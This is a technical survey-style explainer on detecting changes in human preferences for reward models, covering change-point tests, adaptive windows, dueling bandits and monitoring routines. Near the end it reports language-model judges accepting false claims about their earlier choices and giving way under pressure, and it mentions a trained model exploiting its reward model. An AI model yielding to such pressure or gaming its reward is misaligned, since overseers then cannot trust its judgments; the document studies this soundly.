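Each delay assumes a threshold of ln 1000 and a test designed for that size of drop. Halving the size of a small drop roughly quadruples the delay. For a product that collects a few dozen ratings a week, the test could detect a reversal of preferences within weeks but might take more than a year to detect a five-point drop.

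### When the size of the shift is unknown

Developers rarely know in advance how far agreement will fall. If they design the test for 55% and the true rate drops to 50%, the delay is 84 comparisons, slightly longer than the 79 for a test designed for 50%. If the rate drops only to 60%, the delay is about 395 comparisons, compared with 306 for a test designed for 60%. The test fails if the rate stays above about 63%, for example at 65%, because the score still tends to go down and only chance will set off an alarm.

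A test designed for a smaller drop can detect smaller changes, but it responds more slowly to large ones. A test designed for a fall to 65% takes about 240 comparisons to detect a fall to 55%. Developers can instead run several tests at once, each designed for a different drop, so they don't have to guess the size of the drop in advance. With three tests, false alarms are at most three times as frequent, and raising every threshold by ln 3 restores the original guarantee. This adds only about 22 comparisons to the delay in detecting a fall to 55%.

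An error in the starting rate can do more harm. If agreement was really 65% all along and developers believed it was 70%, false alarms would come less than 2,000 comparisons apart on average, instead of more than 20,000. An error that large is quite possible if the starting rate is estimated from only 200 comparisons. Dependent answers can also cause false alarms. One unusual rater who labels 200 comparisons in a row can trigger one even though nobody's preferences have changed.

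The test can also miss a real shift. If raters start to agree with the model more often about tone and less often about length, the overall agreement rate may stay at 70%. Running a separate test for each topic would help, but it would produce more false alarms and leave fewer comparisons for each test.

### Estimating how long current preferences have lasted

A CUSUM alarm doesn't show how much of the earlier data still applies. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) addresses this by estimating the run length, the number of observations since the last change point. According to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013), Fearnhead and Liu independently derived the same approach in 2007.

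The method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them after each answer:

1. For each run length, predict the next answer using only the answers in that run.
2. Multiply the run length's probability by the probability it gave to the answer that arrived.
3. Move a share 1 − s of the result to a run one answer longer, and put the remaining share s into a new run of length zero.
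4. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The switch probability s has the same role as in a goal filter. Adams and MacKay also allow it to depend on the age of the run, which would suit preferences that tend to change after a typical interval. Unlike a goal filter, their method doesn't need a list of possible new preferences. It starts each new run with a broad prior and estimates the run's rate from the answers.

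For yes–no data, if every agreement rate is equally likely beforehand, the predicted probability of another agreement in the first step is (a + 1)/(a + d + 2) after a run with a agreements and d disagreements. After a run of 100 comparisons with 70 agreements, five disagreements in a row are about 52 times as likely if a new run began just before them as if the old run continued. With s = 0.01, the odds that a new run began there are still only about 0.5 to 1. After eight disagreements in a row, they are nearly 9 to 1.

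The method predicts the next answer by averaging the predictions from all run lengths, weighting each by the probability of that run length. In effect, it uses windows of every length at once. While preferences hold steady, most of the weight goes to long runs and the estimate becomes precise. After a shift, the weight moves to short runs and the estimate becomes noisier until new answers accumulate.

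Each update takes more computation as the record grows, because every past moment is a possible change point. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths in the tail whose combined probability is below some small value, such as 0.0001. The average computation per update then depends on the typical run length.

"Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection" demonstrates its method on measurements from drilling a well, daily stock returns from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. In the drilling data, the estimated run length (the number of observations since the last change) dropped to zero at visible jumps in the measurements. The demonstrations compare the output with jumps or known events and do not measure false alarms or detection delay.

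*Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023) notes that research on the method rarely analyzed either quantity. It describes a modified version for yes–no data that discards earlier answers when a more recent starting point explains the data better, with proven limits on both kinds of error. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives a similar result for answers with more than two categories, such as comparisons that allow ties.

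Like windows and discounting, the original method has trouble with recurring and partial shifts. It assumes that the rates before and after a change point are unrelated, and it keeps a single run length for all the feedback.

### A window that adjusts its own length

Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, needs no prior and no switch probability. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that users would not have to guess how fast their data change. The window grows with each new answer. After each one, the method considers ways of splitting the window into an older part and a newer part, and drops old answers if the averages of the two parts differ by more than

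$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}$$

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of answers in the two parts, n is their total, and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. The cutoff is large when either part is short, so a few unusual answers at the end of the window do not cause a cut.

If the same fall from 70% to 55% comes after 1,000 comparisons at the old rate, ADWIN with δ = 0.001 needs about 530 new answers before the difference of 0.15 exceeds the cutoff. This setting allows at most one false alarm per 1,000 comparisons on average. CUSUM needed about 140 answers with a similar guarantee. Much of the extra delay comes from not knowing either rate in advance, and part comes from using a formula that holds for any data between 0 and 1.

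ADWIN suits developers who mainly want a current estimate. Unlike a fixed-length window, it keeps the whole record while the average is stable and drops old comparisons only after finding evidence of a change. Under gradual drift, it shortens the window once the accumulated difference is large enough. But for 530 comparisons after the abrupt fall, its estimate mixes old and new preferences, so a system that relied on it alone would be slow to correct itself.

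In *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing*, Grulich, Saitenmacher and colleagues list changed user preferences among the shifts that ADWIN can handle, and speed it up by running parts of it in parallel. The speed matters for clicks, which arrive in huge numbers. With paid raters, the delay in detecting a change comes from waiting for enough answers, so faster computation does not shorten it.

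All these methods fail if preferences change again too soon. *A Note on Online Change Point Detection* (2020) proves that reliable detection is impossible when the squared size of the jump, times the number of observations between changes, divided by the noise variance, is too small. If a rater's mood changes every 20 comparisons, a 15-point swing in agreement will probably be indistinguishable from noise.

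### Finding past changes in a stored dataset

An agreement rate is one number, but a dataset of comparisons usually concerns many items, each with its own reward. Li, Wang and Rinaldo (2022), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data*, look for moments when any of those rewards changed. They divide the timeline into segments and fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each. The best division minimizes

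$$\sum_{\text{segments}} \text{misfit of the segment's best model} \;+\; c \times \text{number of segments}$$

The misfit is the usual sum of negative log probabilities. Adding a segment can only reduce it, so without the penalty c the method would put a change point almost everywhere.

For the rater who preferred A in 70% of the first 100 comparisons and 30% of the next 100, a single model predicts 50% throughout and has a misfit of 200 × ln 2, or about 139. Two models, split at the midpoint, have a combined misfit of about 122. The split reduces the misfit by about 16.5, so the method accepts it if c is smaller than that. If the same answers came in random order, a split at the midpoint would reduce the misfit very little, and the method would reject it at a moderate value of c.

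There are 2⁹⁹⁹ ways to divide 1,000 comparisons into consecutive segments, too many to check one by one. Dynamic programming avoids this by solving short records first. In the best division of the first 500 comparisons, everything before the final segment must also be divided in the best way. The algorithm therefore tries each starting point for the final segment and looks up the stored answer for the rest. For 1,000 comparisons, it fits about 500,000 segments. A second step reexamines the data around each estimated change point to place it more precisely.

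Li and colleagues prove that the method finds the right number of changes, and places them accurately, if the changes are large enough and far enough apart. When every pair of items is equally likely to come up, the condition is roughly

$$\Delta\,\kappa^2 \;\gtrsim\; K\,n^2 \log(Tn)$$

where Δ is the smallest number of comparisons between changes, κ is the smallest jump, K is the number of changes, n is the number of items and T is the total number of comparisons. The full condition is stricter when some items almost always lose. The jump κ is the distance between the old and new lists of rewards, so it combines the changes in all the items.

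Halving the jump quadruples the spacing needed. Doubling the number of items also quadruples it if the total jump stays the same. This happens when only one item's reward changes and the added items are stable, because a smaller share of the comparisons then involves the item that changed. If every item's reward changes by a similar amount, κ² grows with the number of items, and doubling the items only doubles the spacing. Broad changes in taste are therefore much easier to locate than a change in preference for one item.

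In simulations, the researchers compared their method with an alternative they built from existing techniques, since no existing method handled several changes. They ran 100 trials per setting. The error is the largest distance, counted in comparisons, from any true change point to its nearest estimate or from any estimate to its nearest true change point.

| Items | Changes | Comparisons between changes | Average error, new method | Average error, alternative | Right number of changes, new method | Right number, alternative |
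|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 500 | 9 | 15 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 3 | 800 | 9 | 241 | 100% | 40% |
| 100 | 2 | 1,000 | 13 | 112 | 100% | 79% |
| 100 | 3 | 2,000 | 12 | 412 | 100% | 57% |

With 100 items there are 4,950 possible pairs, so most pairs never came up in a segment of 1,000 comparisons. The method still worked because the Bradley–Terry model combines all the comparisons that include an item, and each item appeared about 20 times per segment. The changes were also extreme. Some reversed the whole ranking and others swapped its top and bottom halves, while real preferences rarely shift that much at once.

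For their real-data example, Li and colleagues applied the method to games among 24 National Basketball Association teams from the 1980–81 season to 2015–16, treating each game as a comparison, and found seven changes in the teams' relative strength. They matched the resulting periods to famous events, such as Michael Jordan's retirement in 1998. These matches are weak support, because a long sporting history contains a plausible event for almost any date.

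### Using what is known about the items

*Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates* (Han and Lee, 2024) adds measured features to the model, so that an item's reward is its own score plus a weighted sum of its features. The features of a chatbot response might include its length or number of headings. A change in the weight on length could then show up in comparisons of many different responses.

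They also replace the adjustable penalty c with a minimum description length rule, which selects the model that gives the shortest encoding of the data. Recording a segment's date and parameters lengthens the encoding, so the rule adds a segment only if it shortens the encoding of the answers by more than that. Their search algorithm, PELT, speeds up dynamic programming by discarding starting points that can no longer be part of the best solution.

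In simulations with five features, Han and Lee's method found the right number of changes in 96–98% of trials, compared with 60–95% for the earlier method, which received no features. In simulations without features, the rates were 96–100% for Han and Lee's method and 69–93% for the earlier one. Han and Lee suggest that the earlier method did worse because c was poorly chosen.

The results without features are hard to reconcile with the setup as described. If item scores lie between −0.3 and 0.3, a typical change provides only about 0.015 nats of evidence per comparison. With 10 items and 400 comparisons per segment, the total is about 6 nats, while the description-length rule requires about 30 to add a segment. The simulated changes were probably larger than the text indicates.

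On the same basketball seasons, the new method found nine changes instead of seven. Five of the dates match, and all five fall between seasons. The others differ, which illustrates how much a list of change points can depend on the model and the penalty for complexity. Han and Lee also report a misfit about 10% lower, but adding segments reduces the misfit on the games used for fitting whether or not the changes are real.

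### Comparing two periods

Developers sometimes suspect that preferences changed on a particular date, such as the day a company released a new version of its chatbot. They can then test whether comparisons from before and after that date have the same underlying probabilities. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) provides a test that does not assume the Bradley–Terry model.

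Suppose raters judge each pair of items k times in each period, and the chance of preferring the first item is p before the date and q after it. The test computes a score for every pair that averages

$$\frac{k}{2}(p-q)^2$$

and adds up the scores. The total averages zero if nothing changed. Because the difference is squared, changes in opposite directions add together instead of canceling, so the test can detect a shift that leaves the overall agreement rate at 70%.

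The researchers judge whether a total is unusually large by repeatedly shuffling each pair's answers between the two periods and recomputing the total. If 1% of shuffles produce a total at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01. When one person supplies many related answers, as in a full ranking, the shuffle must move all of that person's answers together. Otherwise the test treats them as independent and exaggerates the evidence for a change.

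In one application, crowdworkers either compared items directly or gave them numerical ratings, which the researchers converted into comparisons. The data covered 74 items, including photographs and product taglines. The test found a difference between the 2,017 direct comparisons and the 1,671 converted ones (p = 0.003). A project that switches from ratings to comparisons halfway through could therefore record a shift even if its raters' preferences stayed the same.

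The test found no change in the relative strength of 67 European soccer teams between two consecutive seasons (p = 0.971). But each pair of teams met only twice a season, and the researchers dropped draws. A draw left a pair with at most one result for that season, so the pair contributed nothing to the total. With so little data, the test could easily have missed a real change.

### When each pair is rated only once

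Chatbot developers often generate new responses for each prompt and ask for one judgment of each pair. The two-sample test cannot detect a shift from such data, and Rastogi and colleagues prove that no other test can do so reliably without making assumptions about the data. With at most one comparison per pair in each period, the probabilities of a false alarm and a missed shift add up to at least one half in the worst case, even if the shift is large.

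For example, suppose raters are indifferent between the responses in each of 1,000 pairs, so every answer is a coin toss. Later, they develop a firm preference in every pair, for the first response in some and the second in others, with no pattern. With one answer per pair, the data still look like 1,000 coin tosses. A second answer for each pair would reveal the change, because the two answers would match half the time before it and always after it.

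The Bradley–Terry model can get around this if the same responses appear in several pairs, as in the simulations with 100 items, but not if every response appears only once. In that case, 1,000 comparisons involve 2,000 items, each with its own reward to estimate from a single answer. The method of Li and colleagues could fit every answer perfectly by giving each winner a very high reward, so adding a change point would never improve the fit. Han and Lee's features do not fully solve the problem, because their model still has a separate score for each item and their theory requires repeated comparisons.

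The alternative is to assume that different responses have something in common. Developers can sort responses into types, such as short and long, and count how often each type wins before and after a date. This gives hundreds of answers for each pair of types, but if the long responses get worse, it will look as though raters have turned against length. CUSUM on agreement relies on the reward model to connect the responses, and can also raise a false alarm when new prompts are harder for the model to judge. Repeating a fixed set of pairs in every period avoids these assumptions for those pairs, but leaves fewer judgments for new ones.

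## Choosing which comparisons to ask for while preferences move

A test can detect a shift in preferences only if the data include comparisons that the shift affects. When a system chooses the comparisons itself, it may never collect them. Suppose a writing assistant drafts each email in two of ten styles and records which draft the user sends. After a few hundred emails, it shows only the formal and brief styles, because those won most often. If the user later comes to like the friendly style best, the record looks the same as before, with formal still beating brief 60% of the time. Discounting old answers can't reveal the change, because the recent answers don't include the friendly style.

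This is probably why the review system that Roy and colleagues simulated recovered poorly when it always chose the top-scoring sentences. A system can instead choose what to show partly for what it will learn, much as the cooking robot acted to reveal the person's recipe. But this can mean showing a style that the user probably dislikes, and the theory of dueling bandits measures the resulting loss.

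### Dueling bandits and dynamic regret

A dueling bandit is a learning problem with K options and T rounds. In each round the learner picks two options and sees which one wins. Option i beats option j in round t with probability P_t(i, j), which can change between rounds. Most of the theory assumes that in every round there is a Condorcet winner, a*_t, an option that beats each of the others with probability greater than 1/2.

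Dynamic regret is the learner's total loss compared with showing the best option of the moment in every round:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\left(P_t(a^*_t, i_t) - \frac{1}{2}\right) + \left(P_t(a^*_t, j_t) - \frac{1}{2}\right)}{2}$$

If the assistant shows the best style alongside one that loses to it 70% of the time, the regret for that round is (0 + 0.2)/2, or 0.1. The assistant may also pick the same style twice, and regret is zero when both picks are the best style.

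An older measure, static regret, compares the learner with a single option held fixed for all T rounds. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) show in *ANACONDA* why this is too lenient. In their example, the first of two options always wins in the first half of the rounds and always loses in the second half. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner that shows only the first option has a static regret of zero, because neither option does better overall. Its dynamic regret is 2,500, or 0.5 for each of the last 5,000 rounds.

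### How regret grows with the amount of change

*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) gave the first algorithm with guarantees on dynamic regret. It runs two copies of a standard bandit algorithm, one to pick each of the two options being compared. Each copy keeps a weight for every option and raises it when that option wins. After each round, the copy also gives every option a small share of the total weight, so an option that has lost for a long time can recover quickly. The spreading step in a goal filter has a similar effect.

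With S abrupt switches, the regret is at most about

$$\sqrt{SKT}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10 options, 10,000 rounds and 5 switches, this is √500,000, or about 707. A learner that always showed the worst possible pair could lose up to 5,000. With a million rounds and the same five switches the bound is ten times larger, so the average loss per round falls from 0.07 to 0.007.

Including the logarithm raises 707 to about 10,000, which is more than the maximum possible regret, so the formula is useful for understanding how regret grows but not for predicting its size. Saha and Gupta also prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth rate in the worst case.

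For gradual change they use V, which adds up the largest change in any pair's probability from each round to the next. It resembles the variation budget but applies to probabilities instead of reward parameters. The main term of the bound is

$$V^{1/3} K^{1/3} T^{2/3}$$

With the same options and rounds and V = 1, this gives 1,000. Eight times as much movement doubles it.

Both results require the designer to know S or V in advance. Without S, the guarantee for abrupt switches weakens to S√(KT), or about 1,581 in the example. S also determines how much the algorithm explores. With S = 5, the recommended settings make 14% of each copy's picks completely random, so even the least popular of the ten options appears about once every 36 rounds.

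In simulations, regret grew at the predicted rates, but an earlier algorithm with no guarantee on dynamic regret did almost as well. The simulated switches typically moved each probability by only about 5 percentage points, which may have been too little to reveal a difference between the methods.

### Changes that make no difference

Many changes in preference don't affect what a system should show. Kleine Buening and Saha give an example in which one option has a 55% chance of beating each of the other two in every round, while the second option is certain to beat the third in one round and certain to lose to it in the next. The best choice never changes, but V is about 10,000 over 10,000 rounds. With three options, the formula for gradual change then gives a regret of about 14,000, above the maximum of 5,000.

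The bound for abrupt switches avoids this problem because S can be defined as the number of times the best option changes. The designer still has to know S in advance.

### How ANACONDA adapts

ANACONDA removes the need to know S. It works in episodes:

1. At the start of an episode, put every option in play and on a list of good options.
2. In each round, compare two options picked at random from those in play.
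3. Drop an option once another has beaten it over some stretch of rounds by more than chance would explain.
4. At random times, bring every option back for a trial period, called a replay.
5. When the list of good options is empty, discard the history and start a new episode.

Suppose only the formal style remains on the algorithm's list, and the user comes to prefer the friendly one. During a long enough replay, friendly beats formal often enough for the algorithm to drop formal too. The list is then empty, so the algorithm restarts. Kleine Buening and Saha prove that, with high probability, it restarts only if the best option has changed.

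Replays last 2, 4, 8 or more rounds, and longer ones start less often. The chance that a replay of m rounds starts in a given round is 1/√(m × rounds since the episode began). After 100 rounds, this is 5% for a replay of 4 rounds and 1.25% for one of 64. Smaller changes take longer replays to detect, so varying the length removes the need to guess the size of the change.

ANACONDA's regret is at most about K√(ST), where S now counts changes in the best option. In the running example this is 2,236, which is worse than the 1,581 that Saha and Gupta's algorithm guarantees without knowing S. With ten options, ANACONDA's formula gives a smaller number only when there are more than ten switches. The full bound is also multiplied by the cube of the logarithm of T, which is about 780 for 10,000 rounds. The bound is therefore useful for showing that an algorithm can adapt without advance knowledge,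 but it is too large to be of much practical use for a product with a few thousand comparisons.

### When a learner can track only the significant shifts

Even a change in the best option may matter very little. If a friendly tone overtakes a formal one but wins only 51% of the time, staying with the formal tone loses 0.01 per round. Researchers therefore define a significant shift by accumulated loss. With K options, an option has significant regret over a stretch of n rounds if its total loss against the current best reaches √(Kn). A significant shift happens when every option has had significant regret on some stretch since the last significant shift, so none would have been safe to keep throughout.

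With ten options, an option that loses to the best one 55% of the time reaches this limit after 4,000 rounds, while one that loses 70% of the time reaches it after 250.

Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, asked when regret can depend only on the number of significant shifts, if the learner doesn't know that number. Their answer depends on how preferences between different pairs fit together. Suppose A ranks above B, and B above C. Two conditions are needed at every moment:

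- Strong stochastic transitivity: A's margin over C is at least as large as A's margin over B and B's margin over C.
- The stochastic triangle inequality: A's margin over C is no larger than those two margins added together.

A margin here is the chance of winning minus one half. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the conditions allow A to beat C anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time, and the model implies 84%.

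When both hold, Suk and Agarwal's algorithm achieves regret of about √(KL̃T), where L̃ is the number of significant shifts. ANACONDA's bound under the same conditions is K√(L̃T), about three times larger for ten options. Suk and Agarwal's algorithm improves on this by always comparing a current candidate with a random alternative, instead of testing all pairs equally. The two conditions then let it draw conclusions about options it has not compared directly.

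If either condition can fail, no algorithm can do this in general. Suppose two people share the email account and a coin toss decides who answers each time. The first always chooses A over C, but has only a tiny preference for A over B and for B over C. The second has the opposite preferences. B is always nearly as good as the best option, so there are no significant shifts. Showing A or C loses 0.5 whenever the person answering prefers the other.

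Yet in the long run, each option in a pair wins half the time. The results look like fair coin tosses to the learner, and they would look the same if A were the compromise instead of B. Suk and Agarwal prove that any algorithm must lose at least T/8 over T rounds in some case of this kind, or 1,250 over 10,000 rounds. The worst-case average loss therefore stays at or above 1/8 per round, however much data the learner collects.

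This example breaks the triangle inequality, since A's margin over C is far larger than the two small margins combined. Suk and Agarwal give another example that breaks strong transitivity. Neither contradicts the result for ANACONDA, because the best option changes in about half of all rounds and a bound that counts those changes is too large to be useful. The example is extreme, but it shows that a designer could solve the problem by recording who gave each answer.

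Another approach is to define the best option as the Borda winner, the one with the highest chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. A Borda winner always exists, whereas Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits*, point to a web-search dataset with no Condorcet winner. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, show that a learner can track significant changes in the Borda winner without either condition. Regret grows faster, however, because estimating an option's average result requires comparing it with many opponents, including poor ones. It grows as K^(1/3) L̃^(1/3) T^(2/3), or about 1,710 for ten options, 10,000 rounds and five changes.

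### Reserving comparisons for discarded options

The main lesson for system builders is to keep asking about options the system has stopped using. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) reserves a fixed share of rounds for this. Its monitoring method cycles through every pair of options, keeps a window of recent results for each pair, and restarts the learner if the number of wins differs enough between the two halves of a window.

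Checking every pair takes many rounds. Ten options make 45 pairs, so if 10% of rounds go to monitoring, collecting 20 results for each pair takes 9,000 rounds. Comparing each discarded option only with the current favorite leaves nine pairs and takes 1,800 rounds. Those nine pairs are enough to reveal a discarded option that now beats all the others, because it must also beat the favorite.

The cumulative-sum test needs about twenty comparisons to detect that a 70% preference has fallen to 30%. Suppose the favorite beats each of the other nine options 70% of the time, until one of them starts to beat it 70% of the time. The next table gives the estimated regret over 10,000 rounds with one such reversal, if the system shows only the favorite in all other rounds.

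| Share of rounds reserved | Cost of exploring | Rounds to detect the reversal | Loss while waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 3,600 | 720 | 770 |
| 10% | 100 | 1,800 | 360 | 460 |
| 20% | 200 | 900 | 180 | 380 |
| 40% | 400 | 450 | 90 | 490 |

The best share is about 19% with one reversal. It grows with the square root of the number of reversals, so with four it doubles to about 38%. Running nine tests at once also produces more false alarms.

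Exploration does less harm when the user benefits from the better of the two options. Kolpaczki and colleagues measure this with weak regret, which counts only how far the better option in the pair falls short of the best one available. If the assistant always shows its favorite draft next to an experimental one, the user can send the favorite, and weak regret is zero as long as that draft remains the best. The user still has to read the experimental draft, which weak regret doesn't count.

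The reserve of randomly selected comparisons should not shrink to zero as the system gains experience. Roy and colleagues make their selection less random over time, which suits a fixed preference, but they cap the schedule so that some randomness remains.

### From ten options to language models

Researchers have applied dueling bandits to language models, but mostly to learn fixed preferences with fewer labels. An early example, *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024), treats the prompt as the context and possible responses as the options. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible reward model at random and picks a response that scores well under it. This means it sometimes picks responses whose rewards are uncertain.

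Other methods ask for comparisons on which several models disagree, an approach that *AERO* (2026) traces to a classical technique called query by committee. After a preference shift, this could fail in the same way as showing only favorites. If all the models learned from the same outdated answers, they may make the same wrong predictions, and the system would then not ask for those comparisons again.

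Ordinary online RLHF has a similar weakness. In the procedure *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the current model generates both responses in each comparison, and the reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far. If the model now writes in a friendly style only once in 1,000 responses, 10,000 comparisons will include about 20 friendly responses, spread over different prompts. The old labels against that style also keep their full weight.

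The theory differs most from this setting in the number of options. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes that a learner would have to explore the enormous space of natural language. If K is the number of possible responses, √(SKT) is too large to be useful. Developers could make K small by sorting responses into a few styles, but, as with change tests, they would risk mistaking a change in quality for a change in preference. The theory also assumes that answers are independent, which is doubtful for real users.

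Choosing which of several language models should answer a query is much closer to the theory, because there are few models to choose from. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) uses a dueling bandit for this and suggests that the bandit adapts to a changing environment because new results enter its history. But the regret bound the paper cites assumes a fixed reward function, and a bandit that gives old results full weight will adapt slowly.

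*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) includes a bound for preferences that change over time and may contain cycles. However, the bound compares the learner with the best single policy for the whole period, a lenient standard under which a learner can ignore a complete reversal of preferences and still have no regret. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists methods that can handle changing feedback as a possible future improvement.

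Elaborate methods for choosing comparisons may not be worthwhile even when preferences are fixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with an active method in online DPO, using models of up to seven billion parameters. The active method chose prompts on which the model's responses were most uncertain, then pairs with the largest estimated reward gap. It did not consistently improve win rate and took about 20 times as long per cycle, but it did prevent some severe losses of general ability in one small model, Gemma-2B.

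Those experiments used software judges whose preferences never changed, so they don't show how well either method would work after a shift. They do suggest that a simple random reserve is a sensible starting point. For a language model, random pairs from the current model are not enough, because they rarely contain styles that training has discouraged. Developers would have to produce responses in those styles deliberately, for example by prompting for them or using an older version of the model. With paid raters, the only cost is paying for the extra labels, but in a live product some users will receive worse answers.

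## Monitoring a reward model and finding the cause of an alarm

Comparisons that could reveal a shift are only useful if someone checks them regularly. When a check raises an alarm, developers have to find the cause, because new raters or new instructions can set off the same alarm as a real change in what people want.

### A monitoring routine

A routine built from the methods in earlier sections has four steps:

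1. Choose a fixed set of response pairs, and store them with the instructions and the original raters' answers. Include easy pairs, close pairs and styles that the current model no longer produces.
2. At regular intervals, ask raters to judge a random sample of these pairs again. Use some of the original raters and some new ones, and have them judge pairs from the current model in the same sessions.
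3. Before adding the fresh labels to the training data, measure how often the reward model agrees with them. Do the same for reward models trained on data from earlier periods.
4. Run a cumulative-sum test on the agreement rate, with a threshold chosen in advance for a stated false-alarm rate, such as one a year.

Developers can estimate roughly when a change happened by comparing reward models trained on data from different periods. Suppose they train four models on equal amounts of data, one each from January, April, July and October, then test them all on labels from November. If the models agree with 61%, 62%, 69% and 70% of the labels, respectively, something probably changed between April and July. If all four agree with about 62%, either the change came after October or the new labels are noisier.

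At 300 comparisons a week, the test described earlier for a fall in agreement from 70% to 55% would raise a false alarm less than once a year. It would detect a fall of that size in about half a week, or in about ten days if raters gave the wrong answer 20% of the time. With the same rater error rate, detecting a fall to 65% would take about 12 weeks.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix uses language models as judges to check short explanations of why it recommended a title. During tests, people rate about 300 new explanations a week. If a judge's agreement with these ratings falls below a threshold, the system revises the judge's written criteria, and a person reviews the revision. Netflix also adds the new ratings to its benchmark, which began with about 900. This keeps the benchmark up to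 date, but scores on it can change just because the mix of examples has changed, so a separate fixed set is still needed.

*MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system at the retailer Target. OpenAI's o3 model scores product recommendations, and software tracks the scores for sudden and gradual changes. This can reveal a fault in the recommendations or a change in how o3 judges them, but not a change in what shoppers want, because the scores come from o3, not shoppers. It is less clear whether chatbot developers routinely test for shifts in their raters' preferences.

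### One fixed item is not enough

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, show both the value of fixed items and the problem with having too few. They asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round had six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, but participants did not know it would reappear. Between rounds, the team used the first set of ratings to tune the software that selected the AI ideas.

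The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, on a scale from 0 to 10. The unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points, so the AI ideas did slightly worse relative to it.

The data are too noisy to confirm Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the gain disappeared once they accounted for drift in the ratings. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in the unchanged idea's rating runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no drift. The interval for the corrected gain runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain of 0.29. With only one repeated idea per person, the correction adds uncertainty about as large as the gain itself. Repeating several unchanged items per person would make the correction more precise.

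### Why rising reward scores are not evidence

A reward model keeps giving the same responses the same scores until someone retrains it, even if people's preferences change. Training the chatbot also tends to raise its average score, whether or not people like its responses more.

Selecting the highest-scoring response raises the average score of the selected responses, even when the scores are meaningless. If 64 responses each get a random score from a normal distribution, the highest score will average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

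*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows that a reward model's scores can rise even when the responses it selects are no better. Wu trained reward models on data with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in up to half of the comparisons, then used each model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The winning scores rose with the number of candidates for every reward model. Wu then judged the chosen responses with a reward model trained on clean labels, and found that selection using clean labels improved the responses by 0.335 points, while selection using half-swapped labels gave no improvement. The 0.335 figure is probably too high, because reward models trained on the same clean labels did both the choosing and the judging.

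*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends testing a trained model independently of the reward model used to train it, tracking the distribution of reward scores, and looking for responses with high scores but weak independent support. These checks can show that outputs have changed or that the trained model is exploiting the reward model, but only new human judgments can show that people's preferences have changed.

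### Swapped choices and swapped labels

The selection test was part of a study with three experiments. In one, 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. On four of the pairs, the next page showed them the response they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to explain why it was better. They noticed the switch in 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four switches.

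Only 42 of the 200 explanations clearly described the swapped response. Another 69 fitted the response the person had actually chosen, and 71 were too vague to classify. Nobody judged the pairs a second time, so the experiment does not show whether anyone's preference changed. These results therefore do not mean that 91% of preferences are unstable.

Raters are a poor safeguard against software that records the wrong answer. Wu mentions a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that people found only through manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Developers who see an abrupt reversal should therefore check the stored labels against the original records before asking raters about it.

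Replacing people with language models creates another problem, because the models can be persuaded to abandon their judgments. Wu asked 15 models to judge 200 pairs, then calmly and falsely told each model that it had chosen the other response. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. When Wu instead said that the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time. Some models relied on their earlier explanations to spot the false claim about their choice. DeepSeek-R1 accepted that claim 1.5% of the time when its first answer included an explanation and 52% of the time when it didn't. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Even so, a language model that judges old pairs again should do so in a new conversation each time, without seeing its earlier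 answer.

In the remaining experiment, Wu trained reward models on about 161,000 comparisons from a public dataset, with different shares of the labels swapped at random. The table shows the results for the smaller of two model sizes, tested on 8,552 comparisons with clean labels. The last column shows how often McNemar's test found a significant difference between one corrupted model and one clean model.

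| Training labels swapped | Fall in accuracy | Detected by comparison with a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 64% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 100% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 100% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 100% |

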